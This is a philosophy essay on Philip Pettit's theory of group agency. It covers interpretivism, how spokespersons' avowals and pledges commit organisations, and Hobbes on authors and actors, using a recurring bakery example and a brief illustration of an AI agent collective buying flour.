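# Conversability, avowals and spokespersons: when a group speaks for itself

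## Interpreting a group as an agent

Group agency is the capacity of an organised body of people, such as a company, church, trade union or state, to pursue goals as a single unit. People usually take this capacity for granted, as when newspapers report that a bank wants to leave the mortgage market or that a government believes a treaty is dead. Philosophers disagree about whose desires and beliefs such reports describe. Some hold that only individual human beings act, so that "the bank wants" is shorthand for many facts about the people who work there. Others think that the bank itself can have attitudes, a term philosophers use for beliefs, desires and intentions.

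Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton and the Australian National University, belongs to the second camp, but he makes a further claim that is easily confused with that camp's view. He thinks organised groups not only behave in ways that outsiders can interpret but also interpret themselves. They state their attitudes through authorised spokespersons, and others can hold them to what they state. This claim builds on a more modest one about what it takes for anything to be an agent.

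### Beliefs from the outside

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, gave an account of how an observer gets from behaviour to beliefs. In what he called the intentional stance, the observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act on them. For example, someone who wants to predict a chess program's next move could not trace the computation step by step in the time available. They would do far better to treat the program as a player who wants to win, knows the rules and sees the board, and then ask what such a player would do.

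So far this is only a technique for prediction, and nobody need object to it. Dennett went further and held that if the technique works well on a system, the system has beliefs in the full sense of the word. This is interpretivism, the view that a system has beliefs and goals if its behaviour is best understood by ascribing them to it. Interpretivists don't require anything further inside the system to make those beliefs real.

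If something counts as an agent whenever we can attribute desires and beliefs to it, too many things may count. A sunflower turns to follow the sun, and one could say that it wants light and believes the sun is in the west. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, finds it implausible to count the sunflower as an agent. It pursues something, in a sense, but it copes only with changes in the sun's angle. An agent has to keep pursuing its goal through bigger changes in its circumstances and adjust what it does as they require.

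His example of something that passes is a small robot, which also appears in his 2011 book with Christian List. The robot's one goal is to get the bottles, glasses and cups on a table top to stand upright. Its receptors scan the objects continually. When a bottle lies on its side, the robot registers this, along with the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction, and uses that information to steer its wheels, grasping mechanism and levers until the bottle stands. If the bottle is replaced by a cup at the far end of the table, the robot moves differently but achieves the same result. So the robot has a purpose, represents its surroundings, and acts for that purpose according to its representations. Pettit leaves open what kind of representations these have to be.

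The robot also makes two sorts of mistake. Under odd lighting it may register a bottle in the wrong place, which is a failure of belief. Or it may register a glass correctly and then knock it off the table, which is a failure of action. Neither mistake disqualifies it as an agent, because Pettit asks only for reliability in normal circumstances. He adds that "normal" needs criteria independent of how the robot performs. Otherwise an interpreter could defend any ascription by declaring conditions abnormal each time a prediction failed.

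People who study AI safety have taken up the same idea. The Alignment Forum post *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter* applies the intentional stance to the question of whether a system "is" an agent. It traces much of the confusion to a hunch that the beliefs people experience in themselves are fundamentally different from the ones they merely infer in something else. One commenter on the post raises a more practical difficulty, asking what about a system's mechanics would make such an interpretation hold up in situations unlike those already observed. The question also applies to groups, since an interpretation that fits only what a group has already done can't be used to predict what it will do.

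### The beach and the corporation

A child is in danger in the sea, and several people are on the beach. Each of them wants to save the child, but nobody is able or willing to try it alone. The obvious plan is to form a human chain into the water. Everyone can see all of this, and can also see that enough others will join whoever starts. They form the chain and bring the child in.

The rescuers certainly acted together, which philosophers call joint or shared agency. For as long as the rescue lasts, an observer can even ascribe attitudes to the group, such as wanting to save the child and believing that a chain would reach. Pettit accepts this but still denies that the rescuers make up a group agent. They had a plan for this rescue, but no higher-level plan for making plans. Suppose there had been a life raft on the beach, or the same people had been out hiking and the child had been stuck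 on a crumbling cliff edge. Nothing in the way the group is organised determines what it would have done, or even gives a reason to think that there is an answer. The best an observer can do is guess, based only on the individuals, which plan, if any, helpful people like these would hit upon.

If a bakery company's flour supplier went bankrupt, the company's procedures might let the purchasing manager sign with a new mill up to a certain sum and send any larger contract to the board. The board would weigh the cost against the expansion it had approved for the year, and the production planners would then work with the new flour price. An observer who knows these procedures can predict much of how the company would respond to a bankruptcy that has never happened, and the prediction still holds after the purchasing manager retires.

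Borrowing a term from decision theory, Pettit says that the corporation has a *kinematics*, a basis on which it is disposed to update its attitudes as circumstances vary. This basis survives changes of personnel. He and List call the arrangement that supplies it an organisational structure, and he notes that the philosopher Peter French described something broadly similar in 1979 as an internal decision structure. The attitudes must also be connected, so that a change in one (such as a belief about the price of flour) affects others (such as the plan to expand).

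He sensibly qualifies the claim. The facts about what a corporation would do are partly indeterminate, and they cover only the kinds of situation it is organised to handle. There is presumably no fact about how the bakery would respond to the collapse of the monetary system. It also doesn't matter if a company goes out of business before it updates anything, provided it *could* have done so across a range of possibilities.

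This partly answers the sceptic who thinks that only individuals act. If "the bakery intends to expand" were mere shorthand for the intentions of its present staff, replacing the staff should replace the intention, but often it doesn't. The sceptic can fairly reply that procedures do nothing unless individuals follow them. Pettit agrees, since on his account the members of a group agent knowingly go along with what the group requires of them. The remaining dispute is whether the group-level pattern counts as agency. For an interpretivist it does, because treating the company as a unit yields predictions that would be very hard to get by interpreting its employees one at a time. This won't persuade someone who thinks that agency takes more than a useful pattern, and who can point out that useful patterns are easy to find. Requiring flexibility rules out the most trivial ones, but it doesn't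 draw a sharp line. If the people on the beach had gone on to found a lifeguard club, with a rota, a budget and a rule for settling disputes, they would have become a group agent at some point, but the test doesn't determine when.

### Being interpretable and interpreting oneself

Speech has played no part in any of this. An ant colony or a beehive passes the same test as the corporation, since it keeps itself going through changes in the available nesting sites, in the kinds and distances of food sources and in the dangers it faces from enemies and weather. The insects count as agents in their own right, yet Pettit takes what each one contributes to be more or less mechanical, much like the work of a cell in a body. (He thinks that human beings could not form a group agent in that way, because people regard what they do as their own action, for which someone can blame them or ask them for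 an excuse.)

The robot, the dog and the hive cannot speak, so any interpretation of them comes from outside. If an observer wrongly decides that the robot's aim is to gather bottles in the middle of the table, only its further behaviour can correct him. On Pettit's view, corporations differ from robots and animals because they interpret themselves and communicate that interpretation to others. *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* uses this difference to argue that corporations are conversable agents, that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible for their actions, and that corporations are therefore fit to be held responsible for theirs. A conversable agent can use words to form its attitudes, commit itself to them before others and answer for them. The first premise is more contentious than the second, since many people who would hold a conversable agent responsible doubt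 that a company is one.

Suppose the bakery announces that it will close its northern plant in March. The mill that delivers flour there no longer has to infer the bakery's intention from a drop in orders. If the mill then sells its lorries and the plant is still baking in April, the mill has a complaint against the bakery of a kind that nobody could have against the robot.

It would not help to give the robot a loudspeaker that plays the sentence "I want the bottles upright" every ten minutes. The sentence would be true, but it would have no connection with the attitude it describes. An engineer could rewire the robot to lay bottles flat without changing the recording, or change the recording without affecting what the robot does. By contrast, Pettit thinks that when a company's authorised speaker ascribes a goal to it and the members go along with this, the ascription itself *makes* the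 goal the company's. He analyses such statements, including the bakery's announcement, as avowals rather than reports of a goal the company already had. Avowing a goal means giving up one of the usual excuses for failing to act as one said one would.

People continue to interpret a group from outside even after it can speak for itself. Suppose the bakery has stated that it leaves any market in which it loses money for two years running, and has also stated that it has now lost money for two years in Portugal. Everybody expects it to leave Portugal. In expecting this, they attribute to the company a belief that no spokesperson has voiced, namely that the two statements together imply the exit. Pettit accepts this point and observes that people also interpret one another by attributing whatever further attitudes are needed to make sense of what someone does.

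The two parts of his position can also conflict. If the bakery goes on selling in Portugal for another ten years, an observer who judges by its conduct will conclude that it never had the policy it stated, while one who judges by its statement will conclude that it had the policy and failed to follow it. Interpretivism on its own seems to favour the first conclusion, but a group can speak for itself only if the second is at least sometimes correct.

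The two observers disagree about the company's *point of view*: the set of beliefs and goals from which a system reasons and acts, and which it works to keep coherent. The term does not imply inner experience. A bakery that forecasts falling sales while planning a new oven hall has conflicting attitudes. If it has a point of view, something in its organisation will tend to detect the conflict and get the forecast or the plan changed. Coherence is hard to maintain in a group that decides by vote, because majorities on connected questions can contradict one another. Whether a system that cannot speak can have a point of view in this sense is a separate, contested question.

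### A collective of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks through actions such as searching, editing files or sending messages. An AI collective consists of several such agents that work on connected tasks and exchange information. Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task among sub-agents and combines their results. People outside the collective often deal with it through a single output channel, which may carry the orchestrator's own replies or replies written by a separate component.

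Suppose the bakery hands its flour purchasing to a collective of this sort, in which one sub-agent follows prices, another ranks the mills, and a third drafts the orders. A mill writes to ask what the buyer is looking for and receives the reply, "Our goal is to buy the cheapest flour that meets the standard." This has the same grammar as a company's statement about itself, but it is unclear whose goal it is. It could be the goal of the manager who typed the original instruction, passed along in the first person plural. It could belong to the orchestrator, or to the collective as a whole, as the plan to expand belonged to the bakery. Or it could be nobody's, because a language model that receives a supplier's question will produce a sentence of roughly this form whatever the rest of the system is doing.

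It is just as unclear what would make the sentence true. Suppose that the sub-agent ranking the mills has in practice been favouring the ones that reply fastest, so that most orders go to a quick mill with middling prices. An interpretivist would vary the circumstances, much as Pettit does with the raft and the cliff. If the quick mill raised its prices and a cheap one became slower to answer, and the orders still followed speed, then the collective's goal would be speed and the sentence would be false. Yet the sentence might work as Pettit thinks a company's statements do. Once the goal has gone out in the collective's name, the orchestrator might check the rankings against it and have them redone, so that the statement helps to bring about the goal it ascribes. Or the channel might be a mouthpiece like the loudspeaker on the robot, issuing statements in the collective's name without settling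 or reliably reflecting its attitudes. The sales manager at the mill cannot tell from the message which of these is the case.

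## Reporting, avowing and pledging an attitude

A company that announces a plan is doing what people do when they tell one another what they think, want or intend. People can do this more or less cautiously. Someone invited to a friend's exhibition might answer "I think I'd like to come", "I'm coming" or "I promise I'll come". If she then stays at home, her choice of words affects which excuses she can offer. Pettit (2015), in *The Birth of Ethics*, sorts such answers by the excuses the speaker gives up.

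### The two excuses

The excuses are easiest to see in statements about the world. Pettit imagines a community called Erewhon, whose members use language only to tell one another how things are, for example that the berries on the hill have ripened. They have no moral concepts, but they mostly tell the truth, because they depend on one another for information and people stop helping anyone who misleads them, or mislead him in turn. Suppose a man says that the berries are ripe and his neighbour climbs the hill for nothing. The man can try to save his reputation by saying that the evidence was misleading, because the berries looked ripe in the setting sun. Or he can say that the situation has changed, because the berries were ripe but somebody has picked them since.

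People can get their own minds wrong in the same two ways. Suppose a woman notices that she keeps finding reasons not to ring her brother, and tells a friend that she seems to resent him. She infers this from evidence, much as she might about somebody else. If she turns out not to resent him, she can say that the evidence misled her, which is the *misleading-mind excuse*. Or she can say that she did resent him at the time but has got over it, which is the *changed-mind excuse*. A statement that leaves both excuses open is a *report*.

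Someone who *avows* an attitude gives up the misleading-mind excuse. The woman who said "I'm coming" can explain later that she changed her mind, but it would be very odd for her to say that she had looked into her intentions and misread them. Someone who *pledges* an attitude gives up the changed-mind excuse as well. After "I promise I'll come", she can't defend her absence by saying that she changed her mind.

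| | Example | "I got my own mind wrong" | "I changed my mind" | "I broke my leg" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | "I think I'd like to come" | open | open | open |
| Avowal | "I'm coming" | closed | open | open |
| Pledge | "I promise I'll come" | closed | closed | open |

The broken leg is what Pettit calls a practical excuse. She knew her own mind, but something prevented her from acting on her intention. People can offer practical excuses even for breaking a promise, which is one reason they dare to make promises.

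Grammar is a poor guide to which kind of statement someone has made. "I believe that Jones is reliable" looks like a description of the speaker, but listeners normally hear it as an avowal. If she wants to hedge, they expect her to say something like "my impression is that he's reliable". Pettit thinks this default would develop by itself, because people usually want others to rely on what they say, and everybody knows this. Listeners therefore assume a speaker stands by her belief unless she signals otherwise.

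### Making up one's mind

Giving up the misleading-mind excuse would be reckless if people could easily misread their own minds, so Pettit has to explain how ordinary people can be confident enough to give it up.

Suppose someone asks the woman whether she believes that Jones is reliable. She normally thinks about Jones himself, and about whether he repaid the loan and turned up when he said he would, rather than searching her memory for signs of a belief about him. If she concludes that he is reliable, she can answer "yes, I believe he is" without having observed herself. The British philosopher Gareth Evans had already pointed out that people answer questions about what they believe by attending to the world in this way.

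Pettit argues that considering whether something is true can hardly mean checking whether one already believes it, because then nobody could ever come to accept a claim they had previously rejected or never thought about. He also argues that in any creature whose language others can understand, careful judgement must generally bring belief with it. If people's careful, sincere statements matched their beliefs only by accident, their words would have no steady connection with what prompted them or with what the speakers went on to do, and no one could interpret what they said.

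The woman knows what she believes about Jones because she has just made up her mind about him. Pettit uses a seventeenth-century phrase, *maker's knowledge*, for knowing one's attitude from having formed it rather than from observing oneself. In the same way, a cook who has just salted the soup knows that it is salted without tasting it. The cook could still be wrong if somebody had filled the salt jar with sugar.

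Beliefs can go wrong in a similar way after we form them. A person who understands that a run of black doesn't make red more likely may still feel certain of red at the roulette table. Once outside, she returns to her old view, and she wouldn't say she had changed her mind. Pettit calls the excitement of the casino a *disrupter*, an influence that stops her from acting on a belief but that she wouldn't offer as a reason for having abandoned it. To have maker's knowledge of a belief, she has to take care over the evidence and, where necessary, guard against disrupters.

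Saying "it's raining" avows the belief that it is raining, but no similar sentence about the weather avows the *desire* for rain. Once people treat "I believe" as an avowal, though, they can treat "I want", "I intend" and "I like you" in the same way. For desires, attractive features play the part that evidence plays for beliefs. Examples are the fun of a hunt or the calm of talking instead of squabbling. This assumes that attractive features produce desires fairly reliably. Pettit acknowledges that decision theorists usually don't ask what produces preferences, and that some philosophers deny that a feature such as pleasure always counts in the same direction.

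Leo Townsend, in *Groups with minds of their own making*, objects that this account makes people too detached from their own minds. On his reading, Pettit's thinker chooses which question to consider and how carefully to consider it, then waits like a bystander to see which belief appears. She has to infer what she believes: she has judged that Jones is reliable, and judging usually produces belief, so she presumably believes it. Townsend prefers the philosopher Richard Moran's account, on which concluding that Jones is reliable *is* coming to believe it. The gambler who can't hold on to her conclusion shows what happens when this ability fails, and on Moran's view she is a bad model of how it normally works.

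Moran's description seems closer to how people ordinarily make up their minds. But the argument about excuses doesn't depend on Moran being wrong. To give up the misleading-mind excuse, the woman need only be confident that she believes what she has carefully concluded, and she can be confident of that on either account. A small gap between judgement and belief may even suit Pettit, who insists that people avow only attitudes they could be wrong about. If she couldn't be wrong about what she believes, she would risk nothing by giving up the excuse.

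### What a closed excuse is worth

The speaker needs to risk something because the risk gives other people a reason to believe her. Pettit compares an avowal to a side bet in which she stakes her reputation on having the attitude she claims. He means commitment in the game theorist's sense, where someone deliberately gives herself more to lose if she fails, and at this stage the commitment isn't a moral one.

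Suppose a speaker gains 10 when someone relies on her and loses 30 when she fails in a way she can't excuse. Ann fails to live up to what she says about her attitudes 10% of the time, and Bob fails 50% of the time. If they can always excuse a failure without penalty, both gain 10 by speaking. Since both would speak anyway, their listener learns nothing from the fact that they spoke, and he'd be unwise to rely on them for long.

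Now suppose Ann and Bob can speak only by giving up the excuse. Ann gains 10 − (0.1 × 30) = 7. Bob gets 10 − (0.5 × 30) = −5, so he does better to hedge or keep quiet. Avowing breaks even at a failure rate of one in three. A listener who knows nothing else about the speaker can therefore infer from an avowal that she probably fails less often than that, provided that she knows her own record and cares about the loss. Pettit adds that everyone can see she had a safer way of speaking available, so her choice to avow shows confidence.

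An avowal, however, still lets Bob excuse a failure by saying that he changed his mind. If listeners accept this excuse for half of his failures, then on the same numbers he loses the 30 only a quarter of the time. His average gain is 10 − (0.25 × 30) = 2.5, so he now benefits from avowing. Anyone who has to rely on him therefore has good reason to ask for a promise instead.

The argument also depends on listeners being able to notice when a speaker doesn't act on the attitude she avowed. Pettit's lecture handout *Minds that speak form commitments and community* limits the argument to attitudes that behaviour can test, and mentions metaphysical beliefs as an exception. A man who declares that numbers exist outside space and time risks very little, because it is hard to imagine him doing anything that would show he doesn't believe it. A speaker also risks little if she never expects to deal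 again with her listeners or anyone they talk to. Avowals are therefore most credible among people who keep dealing with one another and notice what the others do.

### Why intentions can be pledged and beliefs can't

Pettit argues that people can pledge only intentions, out of all the attitudes they can avow. They might otherwise be expected to pledge other attitudes too, since giving up both excuses should make a statement more credible than giving up one.

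Consider somebody who promised never to stop believing that Jones is reliable. The next week she might find that Jones had emptied the till. A belief is supposed to respond to evidence, and no one can know in advance what evidence will turn up. Anyone who promised to keep the belief regardless would have misunderstood what it is to believe something. (People do claim to pledge themselves to religious or political beliefs. Pettit suggests that what they really pledge is an intention, such as the intention to treat certain texts as authoritative.)

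Preferences cannot be pledged either, but the reason is different. Suppose a man promises to go on preferring hunting to gathering, and then hunting loses its appeal. He can keep hunting to honour his promise, but he is then only acting as though he still preferred it. His wish to keep the promise can sustain the behaviour, but it is the wrong sort of reason for preferring hunting.

A promise can preserve an intention. Suppose someone promises to join tomorrow's hunt because he looks forward to the chase in open sunshine. If it pours with rain, he may turn up purely because he gave his word. He then still has the intention he pledged and has acted on it. An intention can survive the loss of the reasons that first led to it, as long as some reason remains, and the promise supplies one. So he can reasonably be confident about his intention when he otherwise couldn't, because promising gives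 him a motive that the weather doesn't affect.

The difference between avowing and promising matters to the mill that sold its lorries after the bakery announced it would close its northern plant. Assuming that a company can avow or promise at all, the strength of the mill's complaint depends on which the bakery did. If the bakery only avowed an intention to close in March, it can answer that orders picked up and the board changed its mind, but it can't give that answer if it promised to close. If the bakery had instead said that it expected flour prices to fall, it could have avowed that belief but not promised to keep it.

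### What it takes to be conversable

Besides committing itself through avowals and pledges, a conversable agent forms its attitudes in words and answers for them afterwards. Townsend quotes Pettit's shorter description, "capable of being reached and engaged in speech". On its own this is too easy to satisfy, since a dog that comes when its owner calls can be reached in speech.

To form an attitude using words, an agent must be able to ask itself a question, such as whether two of its beliefs are consistent, and adjust to the answer. This takes more than updating beliefs, which a dog does whenever it sees a rabbit. Townsend explains that sentences matter here because they give the thinker two claims to inspect, so she can ask whether both could be true. To answer for an attitude, an agent that fails to live up to its words must offer whatever excuse it has left open or accept that it has none.

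Pettit (2025), in *When minds converse*, gives this idea its most ambitious form. He argues that human minds are special because humans can speak, which reverses the usual explanation. On his account, six characteristically human capacities begin as social skills, which people then learn to exercise in private. O'Madagain (2026), in *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse*, lists them as judgement, reasoning, a reflective kind of perception, endorsing norms and values, holding one another to those values, and dealing with one another as persons. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Pettit described how commitment might also become private. Someone who has learned to make promises to others can make a resolution to herself, for instance to vote, which goes beyond predicting that she probably will. If she then stays at home, she can reproach herself as she would a friend.

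O'Madagain rates the book among the most comprehensive arguments in recent philosophy that language came before the distinctive powers of the human mind. He thinks it escapes a standard objection, that a mind must be able to represent a thing before it can learn a word for it. For the most part, Pettit claims that conversation creates a need for these powers, not that words supply them. If one hunter says the deer are in the valley and another says they are on the mountain, they can't hunt together until one persuades the other, which requires each to learn to look for evidence.

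An experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues partly supports this. Three- and five-year-olds received clues about where to find a marble, and sometimes the clues conflicted. When three-year-olds got both clues themselves, they tended to go with the latest one and didn't check again. But children were more likely to look for further evidence when they had one clue and saw a partner with the opposite clue choose a different place. Disagreement with someone else seems to have made them cautious when conflict in their own evidence had not.

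Great apes showed the reverse pattern. They checked again when their own clues conflicted, more often than the three-year-olds did, and largely ignored a partner who chose differently. O'Madagain concludes that conversation is only one way to become sensitive to evidence, since an animal that hunts alone also benefits from checking again. This is a problem for any claim that only speakers can weigh evidence, but much less of a problem for the idea of conversability, because an ape that checks again hasn't told anyone what it believes and so has no excuse that it could give up.

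Pettit addressed a set of responses to the book one by one in *Reply to commentators on When minds converse* (*Mind and Language*, April 2026).

### Avowals as expressions

Other philosophers use "avowal" more broadly than Pettit does, for almost any statement of one's present state of mind, such as "I have a headache" or "I'm scared of that dog." Listeners rarely challenge such statements or ask the speaker how she knows. Dorit Bar-On, in her 2004 book *Speaking My Mind*, explains this by comparing avowals with natural expressions of feeling. A small child who is afraid of a dog whimpers. A few years later she says "I'm scared" instead, and this too comes straight from the fear. She hasn't first examined herself and judged that she is afraid, so she can't have misjudged it.

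On Bar-On's account, a child who says "I'm scared" says something true if she is scared and false if she isn't. Her father can make the same claim about her by saying "she's scared". Her statement differs from his in how she comes to make it.

Pettit agrees that a speaker who asserts something expresses a belief, and that she does so without consulting evidence about herself. But Bar-On's explanation doesn't require a listener or a reputation, so a child alone in a room can avow her fear as well as anyone. It also covers headaches, which Pettit's explanation leaves out, because nobody makes up her mind to have a headache and so nobody has maker's knowledge of one. Bar-On's account does less to explain why the friend at the exhibition has grounds for complaint if the guest who said "I'm coming" never intended to come, since whimpering at a dog doesn't commit anyone to anything.

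The two accounts are largely compatible, since Bar-On mainly explains why people speak with such authority about their own minds, and Pettit why others can rely on what they say. They differ more sharply over groups. On Bar-On's account an avowal expresses a state, so a group must already have the state it avows. Pettit's account does not require this, since he thinks a company's statement can create the goal it ascribes.

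### Answering for what one says

Townsend's second objection targets the core of Pettit's account. A man called Per tells someone that Oslo is south of Bergen. According to Townsend, Per has made himself answerable for the truth of this claim, whatever he believes and however he behaves. If his listener challenges him, he ought to give reasons for thinking it true. On Pettit's analysis of avowal, Per seems to have committed himself only to *believing* it, which he can do even if it is false.

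Suppose a baker tells a customer with an allergy that a cake contains no nuts. He sincerely believed this when he spoke, he hasn't changed his mind, and everything he does fits the belief. He would even feed the cake to his own allergic daughter. He therefore needs neither of the excuses that separate avowals from reports. But the cake contains ground almonds, and that matters far more to the customer than what the baker believes.

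Pettit can reply that the baker did two things at once. Pettit distinguishes the *semantic* message of a statement, here that the cake contains no nuts, from its *pragmatic* message, here that the baker believes this. The baker avows only the belief. His statement about the cake is still an ordinary report about the world, and speakers in Erewhon have to take care that such reports are true or lose their reputation. He can try to excuse himself by showing that the supplier mislabelled the flour, but he has no such excuse if he never read the label. So he was responsible for the facts before any avowal, and the avowal added a second responsibility.

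I think this reply is enough for the almonds. It is less convincing as an answer to Townsend's point about reasons, because an excuse comes after something has gone wrong, whereas a listener can ask Per for his reasons even if Oslo *is* south of Bergen. The hunters in *When minds converse* help here. As O'Madagain describes the argument, people who expect to be questioned learn to assert something only when they have enough evidence to satisfy the questioner. That comes close to being answerable for a claim, and it arises without anything having gone wrong.

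The remaining disagreement is over whether this is enough. Townsend thinks that the listener has the standing to demand reasons and that Per is obliged to give them. The story about the hunters shows why it would be in Per's interest to have reasons ready, which is weaker than an obligation. Pettit would say that obligations develop later from such practices, so the disagreement depends partly on whether one accepts that kind of explanation.

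The objection matters less for promises. Townsend, following Moran, says that someone who promises to come commits herself to coming, while on Pettit's account she pledges an *intention* to come. But once she has given up both excuses about her mind, only something like a broken leg will excuse her absence, so in practice she is committed to nearly the same thing on either account. Townsend also allows that much of what spokespersons say is meant to tell the public where an organisation stands, and that Pettit's account suits this kind of speech well. The account is a better fit for a company's statement that it will leave Portugal than for its statement that a cake is free of nuts.

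## How a spokesperson's words bind a group

A guest who tells a friend "I'm coming to your exhibition" is the one who has to turn up. In a company, the person who speaks is usually not the one who has to act. When a director of the bakery announces that the northern plant will close in March, bakers, drivers and accountants have to close it, and most of them had no say in the announcement. Pettit's explanation of how the director's words can commit the whole company builds on an idea that the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes published in 1651.

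### Actors and authors

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, "Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated", Hobbes defines a person as someone whose words or actions count either as his own or as representing those of somebody else. The Latin word *persona* meant a disguise, particularly an actor's mask. To *personate* someone is therefore to act in his name, as an attorney does for a client. People also personate themselves whenever they speak on their own behalf.

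Hobbes calls the representative the *actor*. The *author* is whoever owns the actor's words, much as one owns goods. If a merchant sends an agent to buy wool and the agent agrees a price, the merchant owes the money just as if he had made the bargain himself. But the agent can bind him only within the limits of the commission. If the agent bought wine instead, the merchant would owe nothing, and a seller who hadn't asked what the agent was allowed to buy would bear the risk. If the agent had invented his authority, Hobbes would hold only the agent to the bargain.

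An actor can represent something that isn't an author. An overseer can speak for a bridge, but a bridge can't authorise anyone, so his authority has to come from the people who own or govern it. A crowd, by contrast, contains many possible authors but nothing that makes them one. On Hobbes's account, a multitude becomes a single person when one man or one assembly represents it with the consent of every member individually. The unity lies in the representative, so merchants who disagree about whether to send their ship to Lisbon can still be one person if each of them has authorised the same man to decide.

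According to *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* (2007), this chapter has no counterpart in either of the two earlier versions of Hobbes's political theory.

### How members make the words true

Hobbes's chapter mainly settles who owes what once a representative has spoken. Pettit uses the same arrangement to explain how a group can come to have beliefs and goals in the first place. In the bakery it would work roughly like this:

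1. The members acquiesce in a voice. Each of them is prepared to do what it requires of her when she acts for the bakery, and accepts that other members will do what it requires of them. She may complain or make proposals where the rules allow it. She needn't understand how the whole company works, as long as she assumes that it has fairly reliable procedures.
2. The voice states what the bakery wants and what it takes to be true. For instance, the board declares that the bakery will close its northern plant in March because demand there is falling.
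3. The voice assigns parts to members. The board can give the orders itself, or it can approve routines for closing a plant, watch from a distance and step in if something goes wrong.
4. The members act accordingly. The plant manager runs down the stocks, the personnel office writes to the staff, and the bakery as a whole behaves like an agent that intends to close its northern plant.

With one sentence, the board tells the mill what the bakery intends and tells the plant manager what to do. The mill can rely on the sentence because the manager follows it. A journalist who wrote the same sentence would have had to find out what the bakery intended, and would have been right only if the intention already existed. Pettit thinks that the board, by contrast, gives the bakery the intention by ascribing it, given that the members acquiesce. The bakery can have the intention before anyone has touched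 the stocks, because the staff are already disposed to act on what the board says.

The same goes for beliefs, and the members don't have to share them. Pettit says that people who act for a group put their own attitudes "off-line". Suppose the board has declared that flour prices will fall, but the purchasing manager privately expects them to rise. She signs short contracts at work so that the bakery can benefit from the lower prices it expects, even though she stocks up on flour at home. Only her conduct at work helps make it true that the bakery believes prices will fall.

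Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, describes a bootstrapping puzzle about how such an arrangement can begin. On Pettit's theory, a set of individuals becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group. But it seems that only an agent can undertake to reason, so the group would apparently have to exist before it could create itself.

Hobbes's version avoids the puzzle, since each member gives the representative authority separately. Pettit can say something similar. In his lecture handout, he treats creating a common mind as a joint action, like the human chain's rescue of the child, which the rescuers managed without being a group agent. The founders of a lifeguard club could jointly adopt a rule about who decides what, and the club could then use it. Pettit also allows members to authorise a spokesperson after the fact. A resident might begin writing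 to the council on behalf of her street, and her neighbours might gradually start to act on what she has told the council they will do. In both cases, the individuals must be able to act together, but they don't have to be a group agent at the start.

Pettit counts five elements of group agency: the flexibility to pursue goals in varied circumstances, the acquiescence of individual members, an authorised voice, a way of constructing that voice if no single person supplies it, and the capacity to make commitments. Strictly speaking, he thinks the first four are enough to form a group agent, but that any group with those four will be able to commit itself too. (The obvious way to construct a voice, by majority vote, turns out to be unreliable.)

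### Knowing but unwilling members

Hobbes requires the consent of every member, but Pettit requires only that members acquiesce intentionally, whether or not they do so voluntarily. The difference matters because many people work for organisations they would leave if they could.

"Intentional" has a weak sense here. Pettit gives the example of someone who goes climbing in dangerous mountains. She climbs on purpose. She doesn't want to risk her health, and may regret risking it, but she knows she is doing so, and in that weaker sense she does it intentionally. Likewise, a baker who works only for his wages may not care whether the company expands into the south, but he acquiesces in the expansion if he foresees that his shifts will help it happen.

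Without that much awareness, he would hardly count as a member. If the bakery's website made visitors prove they were human by picking out burnt loaves in photographs, they would be improving the bakery's quality control without knowing it, but nobody would say they belonged to the bakery. Awareness isn't enough, though, since the driver who delivers the flour knows he is helping the bakery but acts in the name of the mill.

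There is also a practical reason for the requirement. The voice guides members by telling them what the group wants, and they have to connect what they hear with what they do. A plant manager who doesn't know that the board has spoken can't adjust her plans to what it said.

Pettit distinguishes two ways in which an action can be voluntary. It may be *discretionary*, meaning that the person had an acceptable alternative, or *willing*, meaning that she didn't do it only because she lacked one. An action can be willing without being discretionary. In his example, a man forced at gunpoint to torture someone turns out to enjoy it. Workers whose only alternative is starvation also lack discretion. They will probably sign up willingly if the pay and conditions are generous, and unwillingly if the employer exploits them. In both cases they can help to make up a group agent, because the group's work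 still gets done, whether it is baking bread or closing a plant.

This makes Pettit's account fit real companies better than Hobbes's requirement of universal consent, but it gives up Hobbes's basis for obligation. A merchant who gave his agent a commission owes the price because he gave it, whereas a baker who had no acceptable alternative has given nothing that would obviously obligate him to the board. When Pettit says that the voice binds the members, he means that it directs them for as long as they neither leave nor revolt. His account of acquiescence doesn't settle whether an exploited baker *ought* to go along. The mill doesn't need to settle this either, since it only needs to know whether the plant will close. It does have some reason to care whether the staff are willing, because people who feel trapped may stop cooperating as soon as they can. Pettit observes that members will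 find it easier to go along if they can assure one another that they will all keep doing so, and a pledge is useful for this.

### A loan that some shareholders opposed

Members who go along with a group's voice may still disagree with what it says. Suppose the officers of the bakery borrow two million euros for a new oven hall and agree to repay it over five years. Several shareholders always thought the plan was foolish. They can say so at the annual meeting, try to replace the officers or sell their shares. But they can't tell the bank that the officers got the company's intention wrong and the bakery never intended to repay.

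The officers could have misread the bakery's intention only if it already had one, and on Pettit's account it had none until they spoke for it. Whatever their views on the ovens, the dissenting shareholders held their shares and accepted the officers' role, and so went along with the arrangement under which the officers speak for the company on such matters.

The shareholders would have a better argument if the company's rules required a vote on any debt above one million, because they could argue that the officers had no authority to borrow two. Like Hobbes's point about the agent who buys wine, this argument concerns the limits of the commission rather than what the company thinks. Those limits are also why a careful bank asks to see the officers' authorisation before it lends. Hobbes thinks that someone who asks for such proof and doesn't get it is no longer bound by the agreement.

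The loan shows why Pettit says that a group's statements about its own attitudes *inevitably* count as avowals. Whoever speaks for a group settles what its attitude is, rather than inferring it from evidence. The group therefore can't use the misleading-mind excuse, even if the speaker didn't mean to rule it out. An individual has more choice, since a woman who suspects that she resents her brother can say so as a mere report.

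"Inevitably" may be too strong, because a company can also acquire habits that nobody decided on. After looking through its invoices, the bakery might announce that it seems to have been favouring the mills that reply fastest. This sounds like a report, and if the auditors had misread the invoices, the bakery would naturally say so. Pettit's argument covers statements that settle an attitude, and it doesn't rule out a spokesperson describing a pattern in the group's behaviour that no statement settled.

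When the officers sign the loan agreement, they also give up the changed-mind excuse, so the bakery has pledged its intention to repay. It can do this with some confidence because it expects to need credit again, which gives current and future boards a reason to keep paying even if the ovens turn out to be useless. A bank that isn't convinced can ask the founder to guarantee the debt. Hobbes would call her a *surety*, a conditional author who agrees to pay if the bakery doesn't.

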